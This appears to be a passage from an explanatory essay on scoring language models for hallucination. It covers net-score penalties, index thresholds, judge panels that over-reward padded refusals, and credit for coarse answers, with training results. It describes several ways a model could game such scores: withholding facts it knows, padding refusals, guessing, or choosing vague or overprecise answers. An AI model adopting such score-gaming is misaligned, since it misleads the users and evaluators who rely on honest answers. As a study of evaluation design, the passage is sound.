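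A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat them all with a rate of 0%. In September, before Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test, its *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the leader with 1%. Argon's 4% is more impressive, but it is also hard to interpret without its accuracy. Argon was not in the top three on net score, where third place was 46. Since it made so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

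A model that answers more questions correctly can have a worse rate, even if it makes no more mistakes. Suppose two models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong. The first gets 50 right and leaves 40 unanswered, so its rate is 10/50, or 20%. The second gets 80 right and leaves 10 unanswered, so its rate is 10/20, or 50%.

The net score avoids these problems, but it depends on the choice of penalty. Readers can estimate how many answers a model got right and wrong from its net score and either its accuracy or its hallucination rate, then recalculate the score with other penalties. The table shows the results for the three models with the best net scores at the start of November.

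| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Error costs 0.5 | Error costs 1 (net score) | Error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 56 | **54** | **45** |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | **57** | 48 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | **57** | 46 | 2 |

On accuracy alone, Fable comes first and Carbon last. With a penalty of half a point per error, the three models are practically tied, and with a penalty of three points, Carbon is far ahead. The models might have answered differently if the prompt had stated the penalty. The prompt in the 2025 paper said that admitting ignorance was better than being wrong, but not by how much, so each model had to use its own threshold for answering. Kalai and colleagues expected this problem with unstated penalties.

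Jackson and colleagues suggest that a penalty of half a point might be better. When they launched the benchmark, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) defends a penalty for factual questions on the ground that nobody should make up facts. It argues that in programming an attempt that might fail can be useful, which is a reason to use different thresholds in different tests.

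Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It uses neither the net score nor a fixed penalty. A model that never answered would get the full 5 points for the hallucination component. That model would raise its expected score by answering a question if it were more than one-third confident, because a right answer gains twice as much as a wrong one loses.

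The threshold then moves with the model's record, as it does for a weather service judged by the critical success index. With c as the share of right answers and H as the hallucination rate, answering one more question pays if the model's confidence is above

1 / (1 + 2(1 − c) − H).

That is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 84% for Claude Opus 5.5. Some models could lower their score by answering even when they are certain to be right. Suppose a model has 70 right answers, 20 wrong and 10 abstentions. If it changes one abstention to a right answer, its accuracy rises by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its hallucination rate rises from 20/30 to 20/29, which subtracts 0.11. Fable 5.1's figures are close to the point where this happens. An index with one fixed penalty would never reward a model for withholding a fact it knew.

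### Refusals that earn too much

All these measures also depend on the grader recognising an abstention. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, audited a panel of five language models that had graded predictions about how historical people behaved, based on their autobiographies. The scale ran from 1 to 5, where 1 meant "refuses or off-base" and 2 meant a wrong prediction.

Of 192 refusals, 82.8% got an average mark between 1 and 1.5, close to what the scale required. But 9.4% averaged 2 or more, at least the mark for a wrong prediction, and 3.1% averaged 3 or more. Refusals that included related facts tended to score higher, and one of these averaged 2.8. Across the wider study, judges gave 2 or more to 14.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals and 26.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gulaya attributes the difference to Sonnet often giving a plausible account of the person before declining to predict.

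Gulaya found the refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot confirm", but an answer can contain such a phrase and still make a prediction, so some of the high marks may have been fair. The task also differs from a factual test, and the panel Gulaya audited was built for the same study. Even so, if judges give extra marks for related facts, a model scores higher by padding its refusals with them than by saying briefly that it doesn't know.

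The scale itself has the opposite fault, because it scores a wrong prediction higher than an honest refusal. A model trained on it would learn to guess, and to make any refusals long. Grading "wrong" and "not attempted" separately removes the incentive to guess. It also reduces the incentive to pad refusals in AA-Omniscience, where refusals and partial answers both earn 0 on the net score, so mistaking one for the other doesn't change the result.

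### How much a coarse answer should earn

A coarse answer, such as "the 1840s" for 1843, falls between a guess and a refusal. Kalai and colleagues note that a student who bluffs writes "September 30" when "sometime in autumn" would be true. Their confidence target requires an answer to be likely enough to be right. If any true answer earned full credit, a model could always meet the target by being vaguer.

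People can prefer a narrow estimate that is wrong to a wide one that is right. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked people to choose between estimates after seeing the right figure. In one example, where the US government had spent $22.5 billion on education, most people preferred an estimate of $18 to 20 billion to one of $20 to 40 billion. Yaniv and Foster concluded that people trade accuracy against informativeness. People rated the wider interval as more correct for the flood forecasts in an earlier section, but they were asked a different question there, and an estimate can be more correct and still less useful. A model trained on people's preferences between estimates might therefore learn false precision instead of vagueness.

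In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva, who also devised the faithfulness measure for hedges, proposed testing language models on questions with several right answers, ordered from fine to coarse. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives an example from that test. The accepted answers for the author of *The Golden Gate* run from Alistair MacLean to a Scottish novelist to a novelist. One measure counts a match at any level, and another gives less credit at each coarser level and none for an error or an abstention.

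Ellinger and Groh derive the credit for dates from how much an answer narrows things down. They start from a span of 1,000 years and measure the remaining uncertainty on a logarithmic scale, so that an answer covering w years earns

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365).

A correct answer scores 1 for the exact day, 0.733 for the month, 0.539 for the year, 0.360 for the decade and 0.180 for the century. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and "I don't know" scores 0.

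Suppose we ask a model when the novelist Henry James was born (15 April 1843). The model is certain of the century but less sure of each finer detail. The table shows its expected points under four scoring rules.

| Answer | Chance of being right | Only the exact day counts | Any true answer counts | Credit by detail, errors cost 0 | Credit by detail, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 1843 | 35% | **0.35** | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.30 |
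| April 1843 | 45% | 0 | 0.45 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| 1843 | 70% | 0 | 0.70 | **0.38** | 0.08 |
| The 1840s | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.34 | **0.29** |
| The nineteenth century | 100% | 0 | **1.00** | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The model's belief stays the same, but the best-scoring answer differs from rule to rule. The model gains by overclaiming when only the exact day counts as correct, and by being evasive when any true answer does. Under the other two rules, the best answer depends on the credits and the penalty.

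There is a simple way to work out where the switch comes. Let C be the credit for the coarser answer, F the credit for the finer one, and k the cost of an error. If the coarser answer is right, the finer one must be right with a probability of more than

(C + k) / (F + k)

for the extra detail to pay. Going from the decade to the year requires 0.360/0.539, or 67%, when errors cost nothing, and 1.360/1.539, or 88%, when they cost 1. The model in the example is 70/95, or 74%, sure of the year given the decade, so it should state the year under the first rule and stop at the decade under the second.

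Scores also depend on the starting span. Most people who ask about Henry James already know roughly when he lived, so an evaluator might start with 200 years instead of 1,000. The year would then earn 0.473 and "the nineteenth century" only 0.06, which seems about right for an answer that tells most readers nothing. Without an error penalty, the exact day would become the best answer, with 0.35 expected points against 0.33.

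Ellinger and Groh point out that a coarse answer has an advantage over a hedge. A reader of "Probably 15 April 1843" can't tell whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt, while a model that answers "1843" commits only to the year. But the coarse answer doesn't show how sure the model is of the year, so a model could reasonably combine it with a hedge.

### Training models to be less precise

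Ellinger and Groh trained four open models, ranging from 1.2 billion to 31 billion parameters, to choose the level of detail themselves. They asked each model when and where well-known people were born and died, 20 times per question. If at least 16 replies agreed on the year but not the day, they trained the model to answer with the year. If the replies agreed on nothing, they trained it to say "I don't know". They also added a small number of questions on other subjects.

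The table shows each model's average points, multiplied by 100, before and after training.

| Model | Dates, errors cost 1 | Dates, errors cost 0 | Places, errors cost 1 | Places, errors cost 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 → 3.5 | 12.0 → 18.0 | −34.1 → 9.5 | 30.8 → 17.8 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 → 29.6 | 37.5 → 40.0 | −12.0 → 4.8 | 43.9 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 → 37.5 | 59.0 → 57.0 | −19.3 → 12.5 | 40.2 → 30.2 |
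| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 → 15.5 | 45.8 → 51.4 | 19.2 → 16.5 | 59.0 → 55.5 |

Training improved seven of the eight results when errors were penalized, but only three when they weren't, and every score for places fell without the penalty. Ministral had the largest reversal. Subtracting its two scores for places shows that its share of wrong answers fell from 56% to 6%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 44% to 32%. After training, it gave no answer to about 62% of the questions. This change improves its score only if the penalty is more than about 0.66 points per error.

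Making every answer vaguer can also raise accuracy, with no judgment about when to be vague. Ellinger and Groh cut all of the untrained models' answers to one level of detail, choosing the level that worked best in hindsight. Reducing each of LFM's dates to its century gave an accuracy of 87%, compared with 56% for the trained model. When scored by level of detail, the two were almost equal, at 3.4 and 3.5. For Ministral's dates, where the best fixed level was the year, the cut answers were again more accurate (75% against 70%). But the trained model scored about twice as many points (29.6 against 15.0), so it had evidently learned something about which answers to make coarser.

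For questions without fixed levels of detail, the researchers compared answers in pairs instead. They ranked a right answer above an abstention, an abstention above a wrong answer, and the finer of two right answers above the other. This ranking rewards evasion, because any true statement beats "I don't know", however uninformative it is. When the researchers included generic replies such as "an author" in the comparisons, these won more often than they lost against every model, trained or untrained.

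The trained Gemma lost more of these comparisons against its untrained version than it won, even though its accuracy rose. In 916 of its 1,103 losses, it gave a wrong answer where the untrained model abstained. Ellinger and Groh suspect the cause is the requirement that 16 of the 20 replies agree, which may be too low.

Their scoring rule supports that suspicion. Suppose 16 of 20 replies agree on the year and 19 agree on the decade, and that these shares are the true chances of being right. The training target is the year, which would earn 0.8 × 0.539 − 0.2 = 0.23 points on average, while the decade would earn 0.29. The model is therefore trained to answer more precisely than it should to maximize its score, and the gap grows if it repeats the same false date with confidence. A developer could avoid this by checking how often replies with a given rate of agreement are right, then choosing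 the level of precision with the highest expected points for each question.

An evaluator can also try to get the same behaviour with a prompt instead of training. Ellinger and Groh told the models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details, and to say "I don't know" if they were unsure even of the broader answer. For places, with 1 point deducted per error, this raised Gemma's score from 19.2 to 33.0, a better result than training gave, but lowered Ministral's from −12.0 to −25.2. The prompt did not state how much credit a country would earn compared with a city, or the penalty for an error. Kalai and colleagues argue for stating the confidence threshold in the question. The same argument applies to these credits and penalties, since a model can't weigh a safe "France" against a risky "Lyon" without them.
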